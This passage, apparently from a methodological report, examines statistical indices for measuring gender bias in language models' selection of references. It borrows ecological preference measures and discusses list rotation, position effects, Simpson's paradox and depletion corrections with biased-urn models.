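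Chesson (1978), in *Measuring Preference in Selective Predation*, derived alpha from a simple model in which a predator has some probability of meeting each type of prey and some probability of catching what it meets. Krebs, in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, interprets alpha as the probability that the next item chosen is of a given type when all types are equally available. An NSD of 0.143 therefore means that a model offered equal numbers of men's and women's papers would pick its next paper from the men's 57% of the time, and an NSD of 0.042 means it would do so 52% of the time. This interpretation assumes that the preference stays the same when the mix changes and that the supply does not run down. The supply does shrink within a single list, because a model cannot pick the same paper twice.

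### Three or more groups

The NSD compares two groups, so it has no direct equivalent for three or more. The simplest option is to calculate it for every pair. Each score then means the same as it does with only two groups, and dropping a group outside the pair does not change it. But four groups need six scores and ten groups need 45, and this method gives no single overall figure.

Another option is to compare each group with all the others combined, as Jacobs's D does when there are more than two groups. This needs only one score per group. However, the comparison group is a mixture weighted by availability, so a group's score can change because the mixture changed. Two groups' scores also use different comparison groups.

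Manly's alpha handles any number of groups. In an example from Krebs, a fish had three colours of prey, four of each, and the experimenter replaced every item it ate. It ate 105, 67 and 28 of the three colours, so the alphas are 0.525, 0.335 and 0.14. With three types, 1/3 means no preference, so the fish preferred the first colour, was neutral about the second and avoided the third. With five types the neutral value would be 1/5, which is why Krebs warns against comparing alphas from experiments with different numbers of types.

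A rare group with a very high selection ratio can also lower every other group's alpha. Mutoro, Chira and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary preference of cheetahs (Acinonyx jubatus) in south‐eastern Kenya*, counted only two bushbuck in 12,482 sightings of potential prey, but found bushbuck hair in five of 27 cheetah droppings. The bushbuck's selection ratio was 1,156 and its alpha was 0.90, leaving 0.10 for all the other species. Warthogs had a selection ratio of 58 but an alpha of only 0.04. The neutral value for 19 species is 0.053, so alpha makes warthogs look slightly avoided, whereas their Jacobs's D was 0.95, close to the maximum preference. Both figures rest on a single dropping with warthog hair in it. In a candidate list the analyst knows the availability exactly, but a group with two or three papers can still get a very high rate by luck, which would lower the alpha of every other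 group.

Chesson's electivity index puts alpha back on a scale from −1 to +1. For m groups it is:

ε = (mα − 1)/((m − 2)α + 1)

With m = 2 the formula reduces to 2α − 1, which is the NSD. With more groups, it gives the NSD between one group's rate and the simple average of the other groups' rates. The three colours of prey score 0.38, 0.00 and −0.51. *Rural landscape dynamics over time and its consequences for habitat preference patterns*, a study of grey partridges, uses the index because different birds had different numbers of habitats to choose from. A score of zero means no preference however many habitats there are, but a bird's score for hedges still depends on which other habitats it had. Rare groups also remain a problem, because one extreme rate raises the average that every other group is compared with.

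Quintans repeats a recommendation of another index, Vanderploeg and Scavia's E*, as "the single best, but not perfect". E* is (α − 1/m)/(α + 1/m), which compares α with its neutral value, 1/m. It is not an extension of the NSD, because with two groups it cannot rise above 1/3, and it gives 0.067 for the men's papers.

All of these scores depend on which groups are on the list. Nams and Hayward (2022), in *A method to predict overall food preferences*, give the example of a predator that prefers four prey in the order A, B, C, D. It selects C where only C and D live, but avoids C where A, B and C live. Averaging C's scores over the two places would mix these results, and averaging a group's scores over candidate lists that contain different groups would cause the same problem.

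Their remedy is to calculate alphas for each site, fill in each missing species with the current estimate of the overall preference for it, rescale each site's alphas to sum to 1, average across sites, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. In simulations this was more accurate than plain averaging, which overstated weak preferences and understated strong ones. The method assumes that the predator has the same underlying preferences at every site, so it would be a poor choice for a language model that favours whichever group is more numerous.

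## How unequal exposures are counted and balanced

Dividing selections by exposures treats every exposure as an equal chance of selection. In practice, a paper is more likely to be selected if it is more relevant, the quota is larger or it sits in a better place on the list. If one group gets more of these better chances, its score will be too high even if the analyst counts every exposure correctly. The way He's experiment builds its lists avoids much of this problem.

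### Building the lists

He started with 660 research articles from April and May 2024, thirty from each of 22 fields. All four models' training data ended before then, so the models could not have learned these articles' reference lists. Every article cited at least fifty works, and from each article's references He collected fifty that were research articles with abstracts. Because the article really cites every candidate, few are obviously wrong choices, which leaves more room for the names to influence a model's selection.

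He then replaced each reference's real authors with two invented sets, one with only women's names and one with only men's. Both sets had the same number of authors, between two and five.

The lists contained 20, 30 or 48 references, and the smaller group had between 2 and 16 of them. To find how many lists an article needs, He divides the length of the list by the size of the smaller group. An article with 20 references, five of them from the smaller group, needs four lists. The result must be a whole number, which may be why the longest lists have 48 references rather than all 50. Unlike 50, 48 is divisible by 6, 8 and 16.

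The minority label then moves through the references in turn. In this version, women are the minority.

| Papers | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Women's names | Men's names | Men's names | Men's names |
| 6–10 | Men's names | Women's names | Men's names | Men's names |
| 11–15 | Men's names | Men's names | Women's names | Men's names |
| 16–20 | Men's names | Men's names | Men's names | Women's names |

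He also ran the mirror image, with men as the minority, so across all eight lists each paper appears four times under each gender.

### What the rotation corrects

Dividing by exposures corrects for men's names appearing three times as often as women's. The rotation corrects for differences in quality, which division can't, such as the five women's papers in a list happening to be the most relevant ones.

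Suppose a model ignores names and picks the same ten papers from every list. It picks four from papers 1–5, three from 6–10, two from 11–15 and one from 16–20.

| List | Women's papers selected | Men's papers selected | Women's rate | Men's rate | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 80% | 40% | −0.333 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 15 | 60% | 46.7% | −0.125 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 | 40% | 53.3% | 0.143 |
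| 4 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 20% | 60% | 0.500 |
| All | 10 of 20 | 30 of 60 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Any one of these lists alone would suggest a preference that the model does not have. Together they give exact parity, whichever ten papers the model picks in every list, because each of those papers adds one selection under women's names and three under men's.

The same reasoning applies to the order of the list. He describes the exposures as equivalent in their order as well as in the papers' characteristics. If each paper always appears in the same place, every place has women's names once and men's names three times.

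The balance depends on having all four answers. If the model's answer to list 1 is unusable, the remaining lists give women's papers 6 selections from 15 exposures (40%) and men's papers 24 from 45 (53.3%). The NSD is then 0.143, even though the names had no effect on the model's choices. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, lost about 0.4% of 30,800 decisions to unusable answers, for example when a model refused to choose. The safest course is to repeat the failed request or drop the whole set of four.

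The rotation also doesn't balance the names themselves, and a model can select some names more often than others of the same gender. In *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. If one gender's invented names happened to include more of the names a model tends to select, that gender would have an advantage in all four lists. Drawing many names at random makes this less likely.

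### The ratio for a single paper

He calculates a separate SRR for each reference because the same reference appears under both genders. A paper in the four lists has a quarter of its exposures under women's names and three-quarters under men's. If the model selects it in two lists, once under each gender, each gender has half of its selections. The women's ratio is 0.50/0.25 = 2 and the men's is 0.50/0.75 = 0.67.

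Very few values are possible.

| Selections under women's names | Selections under men's names | Women's SRR | Men's SRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

Only a paper that the model selects every time can score 1. A paper selected in only some lists must look over-selected for one gender and under-selected for the other, even if the changes are random. A single paper's ratio is therefore almost uninformative, and the analyst has to average over many papers.

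The average ratio equals 1 in the long run if names have no effect. Suppose the model selects a paper in k of the four lists, and chance alone decides which ones. The probability that the list with women's names is among them is k/4, and the women's ratio is then 4/k. Otherwise the ratio is 0. The average is (k/4) × (4/k), which is 1 for any k above zero.

When names do have an effect, the average can be misleading, because it gives a paper selected once as much weight as a paper selected four times. Suppose the model's answers to the four lists divide the 20 papers as follows:

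- It always selects seven papers.
- It selects three papers only when they carry women's names.
- It selects three others only when they carry men's names, which is three times each.
- It never selects the remaining seven.

This makes 40 selections, 10 under women's names and 30 under men's. Both selection rates are 50% and the NSD is 0. But the average women's SRR for the 13 papers with a defined ratio is (7 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 0)/13 = 1.46, and the average men's SRR is 0.85. Women's names gained three selections and lost three, but each gain raises a paper's women's SRR to 3 above parity, while each loss lowers it to only 1 below. Weighting every paper by its number of selections would remove the discrepancy, because the weighted average equals the pooled ratio.

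Papers with no selections have no ratio, so the analyst must also choose how to count them. Leaving them out gives the women's average of 1.46. Counting each as 1, for parity, lowers the average to 1.30, and counting each as 0 lowers it to 0.95, which turns apparent over-selection into under-selection. In longer lists, this choice affects most of the papers. For example, a model that always picked the same ten references from a list of 48 would leave 38 without a ratio.

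He does not say how the study treats these papers, or whether it averages over all references at once or within each article first. The study probably does not count them as 0, because the ratios for the longest lists would then average far below 1 unless the model's choices varied a great deal from list to list, and He reports ratios close to 1 for most models. Two other treatments remain possible, and they can give different answers. The NSD avoids the problem, because a paper with no selections adds one exposure to the women's total and three to the men's.

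### Lists with different quotas

All the lists in any one of He's rotations have the same length and quota. When lists differ in length or quota, dividing by exposures can make an unbiased model score as biased.

Suppose a model picks ten candidates from list A, which has 15 men and 5 women, and two from list B, which has 5 men and 15 women. A company hiring ten engineers and two nurses might have such lists. If the model has no gender preference, it selects both men and women at an average rate of 50% from list A and 10% from list B. The table gives the expected numbers.

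| List | Men | Women | Quota | Expected selections, men | Expected selections, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The pooled selection rates are 8/20 = 0.4 for men and 4/20 = 0.2 for women, so the NSD is 0.333. Men and women have 20 exposures each, so the problem isn't visible in the exposure counts. But most of the men's exposures are in the list where half the candidates are selected, and most of the women's are in the list where a tenth are. This makes the pooled NSD wrong, along with the pooled SRRs of 1.33 for men and 0.67 for women.

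Pooling can reverse the direction of a real preference. If the model picks seven men and three women from list A, it selects 47% of the men and 60% of the women. If it picks two women from list B, it selects none of the men and 13% of the women. Women have the higher selection rate in both lists, yet the pooled rates are 35% for men and 25% for women. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

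A smaller error could easily arise from the range of list lengths He uses. The quota is ten in most of the study, so the overall selection rate is 50% in lists of 20 but only 21% in lists of 48. For example, if there are four lists of 20 with five women each and six lists of 48 with eight women each, the women have 20 exposures in the short lists and 48 in the long ones, while the men have 60 and 240. A larger proportion of the men's exposures are therefore in the lists with the lower selection rate. With no preference, the pooled rates would be 26.7% for men and 29.4% for women, an NSD of −0.049, which is further from zero than GPT-4o's 0.042. The error cancels out in GPT-4o's figure because the women's and men's rates come from mirror-image lists of matching lengths, but it would not cancel out in a comparison of the minority with the majority in the same lists. He doesn't say how the results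 for each field combine lists of different lengths.

The remedy is to compare the groups within each list and then combine the comparisons. One way is to replace each group's exposures with the number of selections it would get, on average, if the model had no preference. For each list, this is the group's number of candidates multiplied by the quota and divided by the length of the list. With S for a group's actual selections and X for its expected selections over all the lists, the adjusted score is:

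NSD = (S_m/X_m − S_f/X_f)/(S_m/X_m + S_f/X_f)

With no preference, the men's ratio is 8/8 and the women's is 4/4, so the score is 0. In the Simpson's paradox example, the ratios are 7/8 = 0.875 and 5/4 = 1.25, so the score is −0.18, which correctly shows a lean towards women. When every list has the same overall selection rate, expected selections are proportional to exposures and the formula reduces to He's.

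Another method, the *Mantel–Haenszel rate ratio*, is better for estimating the size of a preference. For each list, the analyst multiplies the number of men selected by the number of women on the list, multiplies the number of women selected by the number of men on the list, and divides each product by the length of the list. The analyst then adds up each set of results across the lists and divides the men's total by the women's to get the combined rate ratio. In the same example, this is (7 × 5/20 + 0 × 15/20)/(3 × 15/20 + 2 × 5/20) = 1.75/2.75, or 0.64, which corresponds to an NSD of −0.22. If the model's rate ratio is the same in every list, this method recovers it exactly, whatever the mix of lists.

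Researchers who fit statistical models to individual choices also compare options only within the same list or trial. Pagan and colleagues compare the ten posts a model recommends only with the other posts in the same list of 100. They warn that analysts who ignore the lists could mistake differences between lists for effects of the posts' features. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports experiments on choices between two products and gives each trial its own baseline, so that only differences between the two products in a trial affect the estimates.

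### Position in the list

Even within one list, exposures do not give candidates an equal chance of selection if the model responds to the order of the candidates. Experiments that change only the order show that it affects many models' selections, sometimes more than gender does.

Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a woman's name and one under a man's. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the CV listed first in 63.5% of cases and the one under a woman's name in 56.9%. These rates correspond to an NSD of 0.27 in favour of the first CV and 0.14 in favour of women. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the CV listed first, and one, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the second.

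Newer models don't necessarily favour the first candidate listed. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on pairs of résumés in which one had more of the qualifications for the job. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, with a difference of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The paper also tested lists of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The models chose the strongest résumé most often when it was last, and less often the closer it was to the top.

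The quality of the candidates can also affect which position a model favours. Yin and colleagues gave three small models pairs and trios of résumés of similar quality, in every order. The models tended to favour the first position when the résumés were good and later positions when they were poor. When choosing among three weaker résumés, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku often favoured the middle one. An analyst therefore can't correct for position by assuming that models always favour the first candidate.

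The differences can be extreme in long lists, which are closer to He's task. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the one correct answer among up to 160 candidates, with the correct answers spread evenly through the lists. The table shows where the models' choices fell in a medical diagnosis test with 160 candidates.

| Model | First fifth of the list | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
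|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

The concentration at the front grew as the lists became longer. It persisted when the researchers numbered the candidates in reverse, so the models were not simply choosing low numbers. The three models are fairly small, and the largest was the least affected. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that position affects larger models less on questions with four options. It also reports little effect when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

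Larger commercial models also favour some list positions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of eight products from a randomly ordered text list. They also randomised prices, ratings and other details so they could estimate the effect of position separately. The odds of choosing a product were about 7.5 times as high in first place as in last for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2.9 times as high for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place, where the odds were about twice those in last place.

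The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 show how position could affect a bias score. If all eight products were identical, the model would choose the one in first place 30% of the time, the one in fourth place 11% and the one in last place 4%. A product would therefore be chosen nearly three times as often in first place as in fourth. Suppose a model with the same position effects and no gender preference picks one paper from a list of eight equally good ones, two by women and six by men.

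| Places of the women's papers | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 23.1% | 9.0% | −0.44 |
| 3 and 4 | 13.5% | 12.2% | −0.05 |
| 5 and 6 | 8.8% | 13.7% | 0.22 |
| 7 and 8 | 4.6% | 15.1% | 0.53 |
| All four lists together | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |

The model appears strongly biased towards women or towards men depending only on where the women's papers are in the list. Rotating the label through every position, as in He's study, brings the score back to zero. Researchers who can't control the labels can shuffle each list, as Pagan and colleagues did with their lists of 100 posts. Shuffling balances the positions only on average, so it requires many lists or several shuffles of each one.

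Balancing the order of the options shares any advantage of position equally among them, but it does not stop the model from responding to position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among ten responses to a dilemma, each representing a different group of cultures. It used a Latin square, an arrangement that puts every option in every place equally often. The response representing Eastern Europe got 15.5% of its selections when it was listed first and 6.4% when it was listed eighth. Both figures would be about 10% if position had no effect. The benchmark's report nevertheless calls the remaining effect of position negligible and credits the design.

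A design that shows each pair of options in both orders tends to understate a model's preference when the model is sensitive to order. When the model picks the same position both times, each option gets one selection, regardless of which one the model prefers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of experiments on whether models favour text written by models, found that order decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. If order decides 40% of a model's choices between men's and women's papers, and the model picks the women's paper in 70% of the rest, women's papers get 62% of all selections and the NSD is −0.24 instead of −0.40.

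The problem is worst at temperature 0, the setting He used, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that scores one option at 5 and another at 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. The first option always wins, so the two options tie across both orders and the results don't show the preference. With some randomness, the better option wins more often. In their test with pairs of colours, the three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, which allows more randomness, eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour quality showed a significant preference for one colour. A score near zero at temperature 0 may therefore mean that a preference is too weak to overcome the effect of position, not that the model has no preference.

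Telling a model to ignore the order does not reliably remove position effects. When Allouah and colleagues did so, the odds of selection in first place fell only from 7.5 to 7.0 times those in last place for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 2.9 to 2.1 times for GPT-4.1. An analyst could instead estimate the position effects in a separate experiment and use them to calculate each group's expected selections, but those estimates may not hold for a new version of the model. In a related test with products laid out on a web page, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row.

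## How pool make-up and quota change the scores

Balanced lists control for differences in relevance and position, but the scores still depend on how many papers each group has, how long the list is and how many papers the model must pick. These numbers limit the values a score can reach and affect the score a given preference produces, so a model can look more or less biased only because the task has changed.

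### The range of possible scores

When a model picks 10 papers from a list of 5 by women and 15 by men, it can select from 0 to 5 papers by women, so there are 6 possible results.

| Women's papers selected | Men's papers selected | Women's SRR | Men's SRR | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.93 | −0.125 |
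| 4 | 6 | 1.60 | 0.80 | −0.333 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.500 |

The women's SRR can range from 0 to 2, but the men's only from 0.67 to 1.33. The NSD can range from −0.5 to +1. It can't reach −1 because there are only five women's papers, so a model that picks all of them must still pick five men's papers to fill the quota.

These limits follow from the size of the group (n), the length of the list (N) and the quota (k):

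Highest SRR = N / (the larger of n and k)

A group at least as large as the quota can fill every place. Its share of the selections is then 100%, and dividing this by its availability, n/N, gives N/n. A smaller group can at most have all its papers selected. Its selection rate is then 100%, and dividing this by the overall rate, k/N, gives N/k.

The lowest possible SRR is 0 if the rest of the list is large enough to fill the quota. Otherwise, some places must go to the group, and the lowest possible SRR is (k − (N − n)) × N/(k × n). For the men's papers this is (10 − 5) × 20/(10 × 15), or 0.67. The NSD can reach +1 only if there are enough men's papers to fill the quota, and −1 only if there are enough women's papers.

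The same limits apply to rankings, where the cut-off is the quota. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes a cohort of university students ranked by grades, in which all the women were in roughly the top 70%. At that cut-off, the women's SRR had its highest possible value, 1/0.7 or 1.43. Only men ranked lower, so the ratio had to fall steadily to 1 by the end of the ranking.

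The limits are tightest for a large majority. If a list of 48 papers has two from the minority and the model picks ten, the majority's SRR can only be between 0.83 and 1.04. Even if the model never picked a minority paper from any such list, the majority's ratio would be 1.04, which most readers would take for parity. The minority's ratio is much more informative because it can range from 0 to 4.8.

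It is also a mistake to average the NSDs of single lists, because the score can go further above zero than below it. Suppose a model has no preference and in effect picks ten of the 20 papers at random. Over many lists its two selection rates are equal, but the single-list NSDs average 0.037, almost as large as GPT-4o's 0.042. If the lists had 48 papers, two of them by women, the average would be 0.45. Pooling the counts from all lists, as He does, avoids this error.

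### Jacobs's objection and Cock's criteria

Even well inside its limits, the SRR is open to Jacobs's objection that it changes with the make-up of the list. If p is a group's availability and Q is its selection rate divided by the other group's, then:

SRR = Q/(1 + p(Q − 1))

For a very rare group, p is close to 0 and the SRR is close to Q. As the group grows to nearly the whole list, p and the SRR both approach 1, whatever the value of Q. When Q is 0.75, as in the earlier example, the women's SRR is 0.76 if they have 2 of 48 papers and 0.99 if they have 46.

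Jacobs concluded that neither the forage ratio nor Ivlev's index can be used to study whether an animal's selectivity depends on how common a food is, because both change with abundance even when selectivity does not. This also makes them unsuitable for testing whether a model favours whichever group is in the majority. The NSD (Jacobs's D) and the logarithm of Q avoid the problem. Jacobs saw no general reason to prefer one to the other, and they are almost proportional until one selection rate is about four times the other.

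Other ecologists had different requirements. Krebs, in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, lists three criteria that Cock proposed in 1978 for a good index of preference.

| Cock's criterion | SRR | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative scales are equal in size and symmetrical about 0 | No, and taking the logarithm only partly helps, because the limits remain unequal | Yes in principle, though a large quota can cut one side short |
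| The index can include more than two types | Yes | Only by comparing pairs |
| The index can reach its maximum at any mix of types | No, because a group's highest SRR depends on its size | Yes, if neither group is smaller than the quota |

Jacobs requires a score to stay the same when the preference does, a requirement missing from Cock's list. The NSD stays the same as long as the ratio of the two selection rates does, but that ratio can change even when the model's preference doesn't. Jacobs defined the rates as the speed at which an animal is eating each food at a given moment, relative to how much of it is left. The NSD instead uses the fraction of each group that the model has selected by the end of the task. The two kinds of rate agree only if the model picks so few papers that the supply hardly changes.

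### Depletion

A model should not select the same paper twice, so every pick changes what is left to choose from. If the model selects men's papers at a higher rate than women's, the men's papers run out faster and more of the later picks have to be women's papers, an effect called *depletion*.

A *biased urn* model shows how large the effect can be. Wallenius (1963) calculated the probabilities of different outcomes when balls of two colours are drawn from an urn one at a time, without replacement, and one colour is easier to draw than the other. Chesson (1976) extended the calculation to any number of colours and applied it to predators choosing prey. When the model is applied to papers, each men's paper has a weight of ω and each women's paper a weight of 1. At every pick, a paper's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the papers still in the list.

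Suppose the list has 24 men's and 24 women's papers, and ω is 1.5. The men's papers have a total weight of 36 and the women's 24, so the first pick is a men's paper with probability 36/60, or 60%. The probability that the second pick is a men's paper falls to 34.5/58.5, or 59.0%, if the first was a men's paper, and rises to 36/59, or 61.0%, if the first was a women's paper. A fall is more likely than a rise, so on average the probability of picking a men's paper declines slightly with each pick.

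| Quota | Men's papers selected (expected) | Women's papers selected (expected) | NSD | Chance that the next pick is a men's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 60% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.178 | 58% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.152 | 55% |
| 30 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 0.119 | 50% |
| 40 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 0.071 | 42% |

The figures are approximate. After 30 picks, about seven men's and eleven women's papers remain, and the greater weight of the men's papers only just makes up for their smaller number. After 40 picks, the NSD has fallen by almost two-thirds and the next pick is more likely to be a women's paper, even though the model still favours each remaining men's paper by the same factor of 1.5. If the model picked all 48 papers, the score would be 0 regardless of its preference.

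For modest preferences, depletion multiplies the NSD by roughly −(1 − s) ln(1 − s)/s, where s is the fraction of the list that the model picks. The factor is 0.95 for 10 posts from 100, as in the experiments by Pagan and colleagues, but 0.69 for 10 papers from 20, so the same preference would give a noticeably lower score in the second task. Krebs notes that feeding experiments can treat the food supply as constant with little loss of accuracy if they stop before the animal has eaten much.

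Dividing the NSD by its highest possible value would make the preference appear to grow, instead of shrink, as the quota rises. In the example, this maximum is 1 for quotas of up to 24 papers, 0.6 for 30 and 0.2 for 40, so the results would be 0.18 at ten picks, 0.20 at 30 and 0.36 at 40.

Depletion also makes the NSD depend slightly on the mix of groups. With ten picks from 20 papers and ω at 1.5, the expected score is 0.145 if 15 of the papers are men's and 0.134 if only five are, because the favoured papers then run out sooner. But depletion can't create a preference, since pooled selection rates are equal on average at every quota when ω is 1.

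### Correcting for depletion

An analyst can estimate ω from the fractions of each group that the model did not select. If s_m and s_f are the selection rates for men's and women's papers, then to a close approximation:

1 − s_m = (1 − s_f)^ω

*A Security-assured Accuracy-maximised Privacy Preserving Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithm* (2015), a paper on recommender systems, gives the general version of this relation for any number of groups and describes it as a good approximation in most cases. Taking logarithms gives the correction:

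ω = ln(1 − s_m)/ln(1 − s_f)

The formula works because, at any moment, each group loses a fraction of its remaining candidates at a rate proportional to the group's weight. The logarithm of the fraction left is therefore proportional to the weight multiplied by the time elapsed. The elapsed time is the same for both groups, so it cancels out in the ratio of their logarithms. The result is Jacobs's Q calculated from momentary rates, as in the original definition.

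Putting ω into (ω − 1)/(ω + 1) gives an NSD corrected for depletion. In the table's row for 30 picks, the model leaves 30.1% of the men's papers and 44.9% of the women's unselected. The ratio of the logarithms of these shares gives an ω of 1.5, so the corrected NSD is 0.200, the same as for a single pick. In the list of 20, selecting eight of 15 men's papers and two of five women's gives an ω of 1.49 and a corrected NSD of 0.197, compared with 0.143 without the correction.

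With more than two groups, Manly's alpha for a shrinking supply is the logarithm of the fraction left in each group, divided by the sum of those logarithms. In Krebs's example, a fish starts with 98, 104 and 54 prey of three colours and leaves 45, 66 and 43, so the alphas are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. Using the fractions eaten instead, as if the supply had been constant, gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, which understates the differences. The fish's preference for the first colour over the third, for example, comes out as 2.7 to 1 instead of about 3.4 to 1.

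We can check the approximation against a calculation that uses the exact probabilities. Haines (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Wallenius Distribution?*, reanalyses an example from Wallenius's thesis, in which researchers recorded the blood types of 215 newborn rabbits and released them. Three months later, 41 of the 95 rabbits with one blood type had survived, as had 34 of the 120 with the other. Haines treats the survivors as the balls drawn from the urn and estimates ω as 1.69, while the ratio of the logarithms gives 1.70. Haines also reports that Chesson found good agreement between the two methods in an experiment with eight types of fly.

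The formula fails if the model selects every paper in a group, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. This can easily happen in a single list with a small minority. Pooling the selection rates of many lists with the same make-up and quota before taking logarithms usually prevents this. According to Krebs, Manly considered the approximation good when more than ten items of each type had been eaten and more than ten were left. Each group would need at least 22 papers to meet this condition in a single list.

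When an animal eats all of some foods, Krebs recommends an index by Rodgers that also takes account of when it ate them. In one experiment, snowshoe hares had eaten all the bog birch by 36 hours, when a quarter of the willow was still left. By 48 hours they had eaten 85% of the willow, so the final totals alone show only a slight preference for birch. Rodgers's index measures the area under the graph of the proportion eaten over time, and gives birch 1.00 and willow 0.71. If a model lists its picks in order of preference, an analyst could calculate the same index using rank in place of time. The prompt in He's study asks for the most relevant references first, so its answers could be used in this way.

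Lists with different lengths, mixes or quotas need another method, because pooling their rates would bring back the problems described in the previous section. Haines analyses data from 174 statisticians, who each chose between 10 and 20 journals from a list of 124. Haines treats each person's choices as draws from a separate urn with its own quota, then finds the one set of weights that makes all the observed choices most probable. Among three categories, the 9 journals on computation had a weight of 0.426 each, the 45 on methodology 0.346 and the 34 on applied statistics 0.228. A computation journal was therefore almost twice as attractive as an applied statistics journal, although the list had nearly four times as many applied statistics journals. The same calculation would give one ω for a model across many kinds of candidate list, if the model's preference is the same in all of them.

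### Picks made one by one or independently

The correction assumes that picks are competitive, meaning that each one goes to some paper at the expense of all the others still in the list. This gives Wallenius's distribution. Fog (2023), in *Biased Urn Theory*, contrasts it with a distribution named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, in which each item is taken or left independently of the others. For example, the catch follows Wallenius's distribution if an angler catches a set number of fish one at a time with a rod, and Fisher's if the angler leaves a net in the lake overnight and counts the fish in the morning.

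Wallenius's and Fisher's versions can give very different results. In Fog's example, an urn has one red ball with a weight of 1,000 and a thousand white balls with a weight of 1 each. The red ball has half the total weight, so in Wallenius's version it has about a 50% chance of not being drawn each time, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being in the urn after ten draws. In Fisher's version, if ten balls turn out to have been taken, the chance that the red one is not among them is about 1 in 11.

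In Fisher's version, ω is an *odds ratio*. A group's odds of selection are the number of its papers selected divided by the number not selected. For the list of 20, the odds are 8/7 for men's papers and 2/3 for women's, so the odds ratio is 1.71. The table compares the two versions at ω = 1.5 for the list with 24 papers from each group.

| Quota or number selected | NSD, picks one by one | NSD, independent picks | Odds ratio, picks one by one | Odds ratio, independent picks |
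|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The NSD falls in both versions, but faster when the picks are independent. The odds ratio stays the same for independent picks but rises for picks made one by one, so an analyst who used it in the second case could conclude that a constant preference was growing.

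The odds ratio is the better summary when a model judges each candidate separately, with no preset number of selections, as when it answers yes or no to one résumé at a time. Counting rejections instead of selections inverts the odds ratio, so 1.71 becomes 1/1.71, whereas it can change the size of the NSD. Subtracting 1 from the odds ratio and dividing the result by the odds ratio plus 1 puts it on the same scale as the NSD, giving 0.26 for the list of 20. Statisticians call this *Yule's Q*, which is not the same as Jacobs's Q.

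The three measures also give different results for the rabbits. One blood type's survival rate was 1.52 times the other's, the urn model's ω is 1.69, and the odds ratio is 1.92. The odds ratio seems the most suitable of the three because nobody decided beforehand that 75 rabbits should survive, and one rabbit's death did not necessarily save another. Haines acknowledges that treating the survivors as draws from an urn is contentious.

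He's task falls between the two versions. It has a fixed quota, as in Wallenius's version, and the model writes its picks one after another. But the model may not choose them one at a time. It could in effect score every paper and return the ten highest. Depending on how the scores are spread, the results could then resemble either version. If the two corrections lead to different conclusions, the data do not support a firm statement about how the preference changes with the quota.

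Fog recommends avoiding the difficulty by sampling with replacement, which makes the odds simpler to calculate and more accurate. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to ask for only one paper per list and use many lists. With a single pick, the two versions are identical and the pool is not depleted. However, a model's first choice may be an obviously relevant paper that it would pick under any name, and a preference might affect its tenth choice more.

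### He's test of the quota

One of He's tests varied the quota for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The NSD tended to fall as the quota rose, whichever gender was in the majority, but the fall was not statistically significant. When the models picked 30 of 48 references, the remaining bias was, in He's words, "still not trivial". GPT-4o's scores stayed higher than Claude Sonnet's. He concludes that larger quotas may slightly reduce the observable bias, and suggests that this is because they give a model more opportunities to select references.

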